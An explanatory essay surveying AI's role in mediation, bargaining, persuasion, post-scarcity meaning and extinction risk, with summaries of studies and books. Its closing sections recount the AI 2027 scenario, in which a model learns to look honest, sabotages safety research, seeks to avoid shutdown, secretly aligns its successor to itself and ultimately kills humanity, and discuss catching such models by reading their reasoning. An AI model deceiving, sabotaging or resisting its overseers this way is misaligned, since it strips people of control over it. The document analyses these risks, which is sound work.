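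In groups of about five, people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. A language model then drafted 16 statements the group might agree on. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these predictions in a simulated election to choose a winner. Participants ranked several winning statements, wrote criticisms of the one they liked best, and received revised versions.

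To compare the machine with people, the researchers randomly chose one member of each of 75 groups to act as mediator, with some training and a bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and we can infer little from it about how the machine would compare with professional mediators. The machine had a clearer advantage in speed, writing statements in seconds while people took several minutes.

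The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average. This is equivalent to one person changing sides in every five groups, since one change in a group of five moves its score by 40. When another 372 people only read each other's opinions, agreement did not rise. But opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may be due to mediation in general more than to AI.

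A mediator could also produce agreement just by favouring the majority. The machine's revised statements, however, gave minority opinions a weight of 36%, more than the minorities' average share of the groups, which was 29%. People still moved towards the majority's view more often than towards the minority's.

The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements had caused the changes.

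These results come from people with little at stake, who didn't have to give anything up or keep a promise. Agreeing with a paragraph about immigration is much easier than agreeing to a border. The machine also doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group can agree on something false. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records where they still differ. Such a statement is useful because a group that knows exactly what it disagrees about can stop arguing about the rest.

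*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, an essay about the system, begins with how slow ordinary consultation can be. Patients, doctors and advocates in the United States took 20 years to agree on a fairer way to allocate kidneys for transplant. The essay also explains how an AI mediator could be unfair without anyone noticing. Language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English, which would amount to miscounting their votes in the simulated election. The rule for combining the rankings is a political choice too, because a different rule could give minorities more weight.

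*Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships on which democratic participation depends. This criticism matters most when the two sides distrust each other. Participants in the experiment never talked to one another, and people who deal only with a machine learn little about whether the other side keeps its word.

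### Peace and governance in Amodei's essay

AI that helps citizens find common ground is a small part of what Amodei writes about politics in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He thinks that technology will naturally improve health, but that conflict has two sides and AI can help both. He also worries that AI is likely to improve the propaganda and surveillance that autocrats rely on. He writes that if people want AI to favour democracy, they will have to fight for it.

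Amodei's plan for relations between countries is an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly and keep rivals from getting the same equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would find it better to stop competing and take the offer. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

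This strategy would end the deadlock by making one side much stronger (the third case in the table), not by mediating. A rival that expects to be helpless in a few years has a reason to act now, and may doubt that the coalition will still share the benefits once it no longer needs to. Amodei says the strategy would require extraordinarily wise decisions about when to threaten and when to offer benefits, but he doesn't explain how the coalition could make its promises believable.

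He is more hopeful about politics within countries, provided that democracies control the most powerful AI. Healthier and better-educated people tend to support authoritarian leaders less. AI could also get uncensored information to people living under dictators, and advise dissidents as skilfully as Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia.

Amodei also suggests that AI could help existing democracies keep their promises to their citizens. Courts have to interpret vague phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment", and the humans who do this are biased. AI can make such judgements repeatably, and researchers can test it for hidden bias more thoroughly than they can test a judge. He would keep human judges and have AI assist them. He also imagines an AI that helps people claim every public service they are entitled to. He calls these ideas vague and possibly "unrealistically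 utopian".

His January 2026 essay focuses more on what democracies might do with the same tools. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he mainly demands in the essay that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

### AI agents that bargain for citizens

Some disputes stay unresolved because too many people would have to negotiate. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap, a polluter and a neighbour could strike a deal without regulation. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them costs too much, so governments impose general rules. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes giving everyone an AI agent to do this work at almost no cost. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal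 capacity.

One of Krier's examples is a delivery lorry that wants to use a street where a child has asthma. The family's agent sets a high price for diesel fumes, and the lorry's agent either pays the residents or chooses another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, every agent drops its price immediately. In another example, the agents of 10,000 residents form a coalition almost instantly and name a single price for accepting more pollution from a factory. Krier would have people decide some questions, such as what kind of place a neighbourhood should be, by equal vote instead of by price.

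Holdouts are a harder problem. If a developer needs every homeowner's consent, each has a reason to demand a fortune. Krier suggests that each homeowner privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and that software turn these sums into one offer that pays everyone the same. He says exaggerating would then gain an owner nothing, but that isn't always true. Suppose three owners would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000, and the developer would pay up to £120,000 in total. The common price has to be £30,000, or the third owner will refuse. If that owner claims to need £40,000, the deal still goes through and everyone gets £10,000 more. Krier's other safeguard, a regular tax on whatever price an owner claims, would discourage exaggeration better.

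Krier acknowledges that easier bargaining has limits. Someone has to decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and he leaves that to law and democratic politics. A poor farmer may accept a low price for a right to pollute because he needs the money now. A government can break its agreements, since no higher authority enforces them. And nobody can bargain with a terrorist who wants to release a pathogen, so the state still has to forbid some things outright. Krier's agents therefore make agreement easier among people who already live under working courts, but two hostile states have no such court.

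Obadia (2026), whom Krier thanks for comments, also develops this idea in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British research agency, about AI agents that negotiate and verify agreements as people's "faithful representatives". *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter, also predicts that agents will dramatically cut the cost of making deals, with results that depend on whether they work within one company's platform or across several.

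Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that an agent may serve "shadow principals", such as its developer, a platform or an advertiser, as well as its user. Krier expects customers to abandon disloyal agents, but they would first have to notice the disloyalty. A reader of the essay, in a comment published by the Cosmos Institute, objected that rich people would have better agents and could outwit everyone else. Krier's answer to inequality is to give everyone a basic agent or credits to pay for one, much as courts provide public defenders, though this wouldn't guarantee that everyone's agent is equally good.

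### Persuasion and manipulation

An AI that is good at finding words people will accept could also be good at getting them to accept what its owner wants. Christopher Summerfield, a senior author of the Habermas Machine study, also worked on *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI with expert human persuaders in four experiments covering 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

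In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated it again. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

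| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited it to messages of human length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from the number of factual claims it can make, which was about 37 per conversation normally and 12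 under these limits.

In the fourth experiment, people received a real £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

An AI that persuades people with true facts may leave them better informed, but inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People's sense that the AI had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

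Mass mind control seems unlikely, partly because the measured effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had disappeared by its own follow-up. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and that few people would spend 14 minutes on such a conversation outside a study. A campaign's reach may matter more than the persuasiveness of each message. Rival campaigns could use the same AI, and small charities might gain from cheap advocacy. But if both sides depend on the same few AI companies, those companies could tilt the contest by deciding which positions their models can be used to support.

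People come to a mediator willingly and expect it to be fair, which gives it some advantages over a campaigner but also makes it more valuable to corrupt. In the bargaining example, suppose A secretly controls the shared forecast and raises it from 0.6 to 0.7. The range of deals that seem better than fighting moves from 50–70 to 60–80. B might then agree to give A 75 and keep 25, although fighting would have been worth 30 to B.

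Governments could guard against this by having their own experts and AI models check the forecast before signing anything. Someone who spends an hour in an online consultation is much less likely to catch a slanted summary, so a dishonest mediator could probably mislead citizens more easily than diplomats.

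## Bostrom on what life is for when every practical problem is solved

Curing disease and settling disputes would remove much of what makes life bad, but people would still have to decide what to do with their lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes up that question in *Deep Utopia* (2024). He imagines a "solved world", in which humanity has developed superintelligence safely and used it well, and technology can do everything that people now do for a purpose.

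Bostrom's earlier *Superintelligence* (2014) was about how AI could go wrong. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024), he explains that the newer book sets aside alignment, governance and the treatment of possibly conscious AI systems to ask what would come afterwards. He also says he isn't trying to sell utopia. Most of the book is a week of lectures by a fictional, older Bostrom, with students interrupting him, and he leaves several of the main questions open.

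A solved world doesn't satisfy every wish. Two billionaires who each want the world's largest yacht can't both have it, however rich the world becomes. But neither could get a bigger yacht by working, because AI would do any job better and more cheaply.

### Losing paid work and losing every other task

The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what's left* describes the milder version of this future, in which AI does all economically valuable work at almost no cost. People have no jobs, but they still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn French, and their children still need them.

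Greater wealth alone hasn't freed people from work. Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would become four to eight times richer within a hundred years and would scarcely need to work. Bostrom guesses that people now work perhaps 25% less than they did then. They spent most of the gain on extra consumption, often to keep up with their neighbours. AI could end paid work anyway, because employers would have no reason to hire people. Bostrom expects a few exceptions, such as priests and politicians, because customers or voters may insist on a human.

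Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a fairly superficial problem. He proposes a culture that teaches people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation, a solution the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) finds persuasive in his review of *Deep Utopia*. Miloš Agatonović (2025) points out that people have traditionally realized themselves through work, so they would lose more than a wage, though a demanding hobby can also provide some of that self-realization. Amodei's view that meaning comes mostly from other people is also plausible here, since friends and families would still need each other.

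Most of the book is about a more extreme condition, which Bostrom calls "post-instrumental", in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose, including private ones. Tiny robots could condition a person's body overnight, so exercise would be unnecessary. A machine could replace study by editing knowledge into the brain. It would have to read billions or even trillions of connections between neurons, work out what they store, and change the right ones without damaging the person's memories or character. Bostrom thinks only a mature superintelligence could manage this, so study would stay useful for longer than many other activities. A robot might also be better than any parent at changing nappies, teaching and giving comfort.

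### How activities lose their point

The problem can be set out in five steps:

1. People do many things partly to get a result, such as a healthy body or a well-taught child.
2. In a solved world, a machine can produce the same result or a better one.
3. Human effort then makes no difference to the result.
4. Some of what people value, such as being needed or providing for a family, depends on their effort making a difference.
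5. A solved world therefore takes away some of what people value, even if every result improves.

Bostrom compares practical necessities to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together. People have always had to earn a living and look after their teeth, and he wonders what would give their lives shape if they didn't have to do anything.

Consider a woman training for a marathon. She probably has several reasons, and the two futures affect them differently.

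| Why she trains | If AI does all paid work | In a solved world |
|---|---|---|
| To stay healthy | She still needs exercise | Machines keep her healthy |
| To enjoy running | No change | No change, though she could have the same pleasure without running |
| To finish in under four hours | She still needs to train | A redesigned body could do it without training |
| To raise money for a hospital | The hospital may need it less | The hospital doesn't need it |
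| To run with her sister, who asked her to | No change | No change |

The sister's request would remain even if every practical problem were solved, because she wants this particular person beside her, which no machine can provide. The argument fails at its second step whenever the result someone wants includes a person's own effort. Much of Bostrom's case for optimism depends on how many such results there are.

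### Bostrom's answers, from pleasure to tradition

Bostrom notes that ending present suffering might be reason enough to want a solved world. He sets that aside and looks for positive goods, starting with pleasure. He thinks people dismiss pleasure too quickly, and that it might be the single most important good. A runner could feel the joy of crossing the finish line without getting out of bed. In *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander adds that technology could also produce the feeling that life is meaningful, which some people already get from drugs or mystical visions. Boredom and a sense of emptiness are therefore easy to fix. But the runner would feel she had achieved something when she hadn't, and many people would object to that even if she didn't.

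Bostrom next adds what he calls experience texture, meaning that people take pleasure in something worth enjoying. A person might delight in a beautiful piece of music or in understanding a deep truth. This answers the complaint that bliss would be mindless. People with enhanced minds could appreciate art far beyond anything that exists now. Bostrom isn't sure whether they would run out of interesting things to appreciate, but he points out that simpler pleasures are renewable. The 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one drunk a century earlier. Still, a life spent only appreciating things would be passive.

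The third answer is activity that people value for its own sake. If the runner likes running through the woods on a cold morning, she loses nothing when machines can keep her fit. She is no longer passive, but this answer covers only what she would do without a further goal, and few people would sprint up the same hill ten times if they weren't training for a race.

People can give themselves an artificial purpose by adopting a goal that nobody needs them to reach. Golfers, for example, aim to get a ball into 18 holes and accept a rule that they must use clubs rather than carry it there by hand. In the same way, the runner could aim to finish a marathon in a body she has trained herself. This would restore effort, skill and the possibility of failure, although nobody would need her to finish.

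Bostrom's last answer to that loss is cultural and social ties. If A cares about B, and B wants A to do something personally, then A has a real reason to do it. Examples include the marathon with the sister, traditions that would lapse if robots performed the rituals, and a wedding speech that the couple want their friend to write. Alexander finds the basic idea gimmicky, since one person could agree to be miserable unless another climbs Everest. That objection works against wishes that people invent to keep each other busy, but the sister would want company even if everyone already had a purpose.

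Being wanted as a companion is different from being needed to earn a living, nurse the sick or rescue strangers, and a solved world has almost none of those needs left. Alexander replies on Bostrom's behalf that most people don't transform society now either, yet live reasonably happily.

Social ties also last only while people prefer each other to machines. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom tells Johnathan Bi that replacing a parent with a robot, even an indistinguishable one, would lose the value of continuing an existing relationship. This is a good reason for a mother not to hand over her ten-year-old, but a weaker one in the case of an unborn baby, because there is no relationship to continue. Bostrom also admits that AI companions could become better friends than humans, and he can't tell whether his unease about this is more than a product of his upbringing.

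Bostrom hopes that other reasons for acting would become clearer with time. He suspects that urgent needs hide what he calls quiet values, such as honouring ancestors or giving a life a beautiful shape, much as the sun hides the stars by day. This is plausible, since people with free time often start to care more about such things. But it is a guess about how people would feel in a world nobody has seen, and quiet values might not seem like enough to someone used to being needed.

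Whether all this makes a life meaningful depends on what meaning is. According to Hammerton, Bostrom concedes that life in a solved world would fall short on the theory of Thaddeus Metz, a leading philosopher of the subject. Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that actually produces value. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good wouldn't be enough, and offers his own theory on which it could be. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't defend this theory systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a given loss of meaning, which people would need to know to decide whether the exchange was worthwhile.

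### Whether a challenge survives a shortcut

Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked on the same problem in a series of blog posts, *Fun Theory*. His *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses the series into advice for anyone who wants to imagine a world worth living in. He suggests picturing an ordinary day in the life of someone who has lived there for a while, since never having to work again sounds wonderful to an exhausted peasant but might not seem so after two months.

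Yudkowsky wants to remove drudgery but keep difficulty. He thinks people should make things and solve problems with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they understand, and should grow stronger over time. He would rather give everyone the same stable rules than have a superior being arrange their lives. Because most people dislike being overshadowed, he wants powerful AI kept well away from the activities that matter to them. He is also more cautious than Bostrom about altering people's minds, and recommends trying changes to their environment first.

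The two disagree most sharply about shortcuts. Bostrom thinks the runner can simply make it a rule not to use one. Yudkowsky argues that having a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to somebody who never takes it. He also thinks that a series of great video games doesn't make a life story, because nothing in one game has consequences for the next.

Ordinary marathons support Bostrom's view, since every runner could take a taxi to the finish and this doesn't seem to spoil the race. But a taxi doesn't give anyone strong legs or the discipline of months of training. A machine in a solved world could supply both, so the only thing it couldn't give a runner is having done the work herself. Some people would find that reason enough to run, but others probably wouldn't.

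Alexander also worries that sport would hold little suspense if scientists understood genes and training so well that a computer could predict exactly how much a weightlifter could lift in two years. If athletes could also buy robot bodies, the richest would win unless somebody decided which bodies were fair. Sport wouldn't become pointless for everyone, though, because team sports would be harder to predict and many marathon runners never expect to win.

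Alexander's favorite idea in the book is a passing suggestion that could answer Yudkowsky's objection. Bostrom mentions zones where utopia doesn't operate, so a climber who falls into a crevasse can die and has no shortcut to refuse. But someone would have to decide what happens if the dying climber changes her mind and calls for help.

### How much better life could be

Bostrom is much less troubled by loss of purpose in his earlier *Letter from Utopia* (2008), a fictional letter to a present-day human from a being that human might one day become. The writer asks the reader to remember the best moment of their life, and says that even that moment is no closer to life in utopia than the word "sun" written in yellow ink is to the real sun.

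The letter calls for three transformations:

- Secure life. People would conquer disease and ageing, and eventually move their minds to something more durable than a body.
- Expand cognition. They would add new mental abilities, which might open up whole kinds of value, as hearing does with music.
- Elevate well-being. They would redesign their emotions so that joy became normal, but carefully, because every emotion has a function.

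The letter's writer offers "no blueprint for Utopia" and warns that pursuing it could bring out the worst in people. The writer concentrates on what life would feel like and says little about what people would do all day, but mentions games and honouring the wishes of the past, which are close to two of the answers in *Deep Utopia*.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith admires the letter and develops its central claim in an essay on utopia. He argues that people greatly underestimate how much better the best possible life would be than life in today's world without poverty and illness. He thinks the difference is more like that between being asleep and being awake than that between a dull job and a beach holiday.

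Bostrom argues from the best moments in human lives, which show that life can be at least that good, if only briefly. Those moments took place in brains that run on about 20 watts and send signals at no more than some hundreds of metres per second, and physics allows far more powerful minds. The differences between human and mouse brains are fairly modest. A long and careful effort to improve minds should therefore lead to experiences much better than any so far.

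The first part of this argument is strong. The second assumes that experiences can keep getting more valuable as minds grow, which doesn't follow from those minds having more computing power. Carlsmith recognizes this problem and thinks that if he is wrong, it is most likely because humans can't value anything much deeper or more intense than what they have now. A brief ecstatic moment also doesn't prove that anyone could live that way permanently, or that it would stay as good.

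If Carlsmith is right, a world that had only fixed its problems could still fall far short of what was possible, a concern the philosopher William MacAskill has also written about. Carlsmith distrusts detailed pictures of a much better future because they tend to be too small and familiar. He borrows an example from Bostrom in which apes deciding whether to evolve into humans count unlimited bananas as a major benefit. But he recognizes that people find it hard to care about a future they can't picture. He would leave the design of that future to wiser people and concentrate on keeping it possible.

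Yudkowsky and Carlsmith both expect a truly better world to be strange. Yudkowsky wants small changes to minds, at a pace people can absorb. Carlsmith also asks for caution, but much of the gain he hopes for would come from very large changes. Those changes could also remove the problem of purpose, since people could redesign themselves not to mind being unnecessary. Anyone who thinks being needed matters in itself would say this only hides the loss.

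### Politics, distribution and the duty to contribute

Critics often complain that Bostrom assumes the hard part is already solved. In WIRED's interview *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'* (2026), the interviewer points out that the United States is already very rich but denies services to the poor, and doubts that it would share abundance from AI. Bostrom replies, "You might be right," and says his book starts from the assumption that everything goes extremely well. Index.vn's *AI poses existential risk to humanity as technology advances rapidly* reports him adding that with good governance everyone would have a share. Daniel Smith makes a related complaint in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, that some people will be "more equal than others" even in utopia.

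Bostrom's reply is partly fair, since a philosopher can ask what would make life good after people have shared the wealth without explaining how to share it. But a solved world would still need politics. Somebody has to decide which kinds of bodies may enter a race and whether a climber may risk death with no hope of rescue. Those decisions affect how well artificial purposes work, so Bostrom's answers depend on them. Alexander suggests that arguing about such questions could give people something meaningful to do, and regrets that Bostrom barely discusses it.

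The economist Robin Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, thinks it quite unlikely that humans would stay rich, peaceful and in control for long in a world of far more capable beings. He also thinks Bostrom assumes the values of present-day Western academics. People in other times have wanted honour, conquest or countless descendants, and future cultures will probably differ from ours at least as much. Bostrom could accommodate some of this, since honour depends on what a person does and who respects them for it. Conquest is harder to accommodate because it needs unwilling victims. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that he wants *Deep Utopia* to prepare people to decide what future they want, and Hanson's criticism is a good reason to include people with very different values in that decision.

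In *Nick Bostrom's AI Utopia Sounds Like Hell to Me*, a newsletter writer known as The AI Philosopher objects to living without contributing. Bostrom had offered children and healthy, well-off retired people as examples of people who live well without jobs. The writer replies that children can play all day only because adults work, and that the adults expect them to do their share later. The writer argues that people who take without giving fail in a duty to others.

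In a solved world, no human would have to work harder because somebody else played golf, so the golfer would not seem to be cheating any other person. But Bostrom thinks some AI systems may come to matter morally, perhaps because they are conscious. If the systems doing all the work mattered in this way, humans might owe them something, and human lives of leisure could be unjust even if every human had an equal share.

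## Two accounts of how AI could cause human extinction

Bostrom's solved world depends on people building superintelligence safely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, think nobody knows how to do that. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and that nearly every route leads to extinction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published five months before their book, follows one route almost month by month and has an ending in which a superintelligence kills everyone.

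### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the authors think that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training them and do not design them.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers intended.
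3. Most goals are easier to achieve without humans in the way.
4. If it came to a conflict, a superintelligence would win.

Hardly anyone in the field disputes that developers grow AI systems, in the sense that they write the program that trains a model but not the model's behaviour. A modern AI system is a network of billions or trillions of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly so that the network's answers score better. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside the network, but they can't yet tell from this what the system is aiming at.

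The claim about goals is more controversial. Companies train AI to finish long, difficult tasks, and a system that keeps finding ways round obstacles behaves as if it wants to succeed. But training can reward only what a system does, so a system that cares about its users could get the same marks as one that has only learned to impress its markers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants liked sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners with no calories. The comparison shows that a process can select for one thing and produce a desire for another. Unlike evolution, however, developers have intentions and can test a model, change the training and try again.

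Humans could be in an AI's way even if it didn't hate them. Almost any ambitious goal requires energy, materials and freedom from interference. People use energy and materials, and they could switch the AI off or build a rival to it. An AI that cared only about something else would therefore have reasons to get rid of them.

The belief that humans would lose rests on what intelligence has done for humans so far, and on AI's ability to run fast and in many copies. Yudkowsky and Soares tell one possible extinction story, but their argument doesn't depend on its details. A beginner can predict that a chess champion will win without knowing which moves the champion will make. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage, though, because chess players start with equal pieces. A champion who starts with only a king and a pawn can lose to a beginner, and an AI would start without a body, a factory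 or an army.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that everyone should stop developing superintelligence immediately. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* of their work contrasts them with incrementalists, who also worry about AI but prefer a moderate message that keeps them on good terms with companies and governments. Each side also thinks its approach is better public relations.

Other reviewers were less sympathetic. One, in *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had hoped to learn in detail how modern AI works and why current safety methods would probably fail, but found the book vague and complained of its "completely abstract argument". The abstraction is partly deliberate, since the book's authors claim to know the outcome but not how it will happen. Still, it leaves readers little they can check about how an AI with odd goals would lead to human extinction.

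The journalist Sebastian Mallaby told Persuasion that a 100% probability of doom is "ridiculously high". He thinks people who want radical government action tend to exaggerate the problem and then understate how hard it is to fix. His host, Yascha Mounk, had noticed that Soares was very pessimistic about the technology and surprisingly optimistic about policy. These views are compatible because the book's title is a conditional. Someone could be nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone and still hope nobody builds it. Mallaby's point is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't show which premise is wrong.

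### The race ending of *AI 2027*

The authors of the scenario wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, as Eli Lifland, one of them, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). They invented an American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese one called DeepCent. The main events of *AI 2027* are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster |
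| February 2027 | Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model |
| March 2027 | OpenBrain's AI becomes a better programmer than any human |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher, makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower reveals that Agent-4 may be misaligned, and OpenBrain keeps using it |
| December 2027 | Its successor, Agent-5, is superintelligent and advises senior officials |
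| 2028 | America and China let AI direct the building of robot factories |
| 2029 | The two countries' AI systems negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves themselves |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors |

Agent-4 goes wrong in roughly the way Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and rewards honesty only where somebody can check the answer, so Agent-4 learns to look honest. It ends up with several drives, including doing research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown. It cares about human preferences roughly as much as most people care about those of insects.

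OpenBrain's safety team notices that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when they disrupt its thinking slightly, which suggests that Agent-4 has been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. But all the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's.

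After that, the AI takes very little by force. People come to depend on its excellent advice, and each government gives it factories and weapons for fear of the other. By 2029 there are cures for most diseases and poverty has ended. In the scenario, December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans could have kept control, but the following two years look like a triumph to most people. The AI waits to attack until it has no further use for humans, because attacking earlier would be riskier.

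### How the other ending avoids extinction

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, so two changed votes would turn one ending into the other. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to communicate and brings in dozens of outside experts. They question the copies separately, catch them contradicting each other, and shut Agent-4 down.

OpenBrain then builds a weaker model that has to reason in plain English. This model is also misaligned, but people can read its thoughts, so it can't plot without someone noticing. Researchers compare those thoughts with what they had intended and find a training method that works. By January 2028 they have an aligned model, which helps to build and check the next one. The American government also gives OpenBrain most of its domestic rivals' computing power, which lets it slow down without losing to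 China.

Humanity survives, though a tiny group of people controls the AI. The authors stress that they don't recommend this ending. Their group later set out its recommendation in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

For the vote to save anyone, researchers also have to solve alignment in about three months, and Agent-4 has to let them switch it off. In a later scenario on the group's blog, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Veld (2026) changes some of these assumptions by giving OpenBrain two American competitors that are only a month behind, and questions whether the company could shut Agent-4 down so easily. With rivals that close, OpenBrain would lose its lead if it paused even briefly.

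### How the forecast has held up

In February 2026 the authors compared their predictions for 2025 with what had happened. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. Some of the results were:

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
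| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The scenario's jump from automated programming to superintelligence takes up most of 2027. If everything after April 2025 takes about 1.5 times as long as predicted, the jump runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moves the jump to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Their personal forecasts were later still. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, gave 2029 as his median date for full automation of programming, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland expected the automation in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years after it.

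Their forecasts then moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project explained in its spring update that AI had improved at programming faster than its forecasters expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo had thought that before AI could automate programming, it would have to complete tasks that take a person three years with 80% reliability. After seeing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered that to one year. One of the graders wrote in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts that company revenues were now further ahead of the scenario and that valuations had roughly caught up with it.

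These revisions in both directions are a good reason not to rely on any particular year. The grades also cover only the part of the story that is easiest to check. Revenue and test scores can show that AI is improving at roughly the expected speed, but not that a future system will deceive its makers. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

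### Turning the argument into a number

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the best-known attempt to turn this kind of argument into a probability. It is about AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how gaining power would help them. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise below, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

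| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
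| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his estimate of about 5% highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Both figures include outcomes in which people survive but are permanently powerless, so neither is a probability of extinction.

The table is more useful for locating disagreements than for its total. If someone accepts Carlsmith's other numbers but is certain that people can and will build such systems, the total becomes 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. That is nearly double the original total, without any new evidence about how AI behaves. Getting close to Yudkowsky and Soares's view would require much higher probabilities that alignment is difficult and that human resistance fails.

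Yudkowsky objects that breaking an argument into many steps makes the conclusion look less likely than it is. People hesitate to call anything 99% certain. If six premises each deserve 99%, their product is 94%, but a cautious person who gives each 90% gets only 53%. People may also estimate the later premises without assuming that the earlier ones are true. In a world where power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, alignment has turned out to be hard and someone has used dangerous systems anyway. Both facts make it more likely that humans will lose control. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false.

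Carlsmith accepts that all three problems are real and calls his estimate a lower bound on the chance of this kind of catastrophe before 2070. He tried to reduce the bias by restating the argument with fewer premises and by estimating the chance that things go well, but he points out that fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also thought his estimate might be too high, because very specific visions of the future are usually wrong and most of the people he discussed AI risk with were already worried about it.

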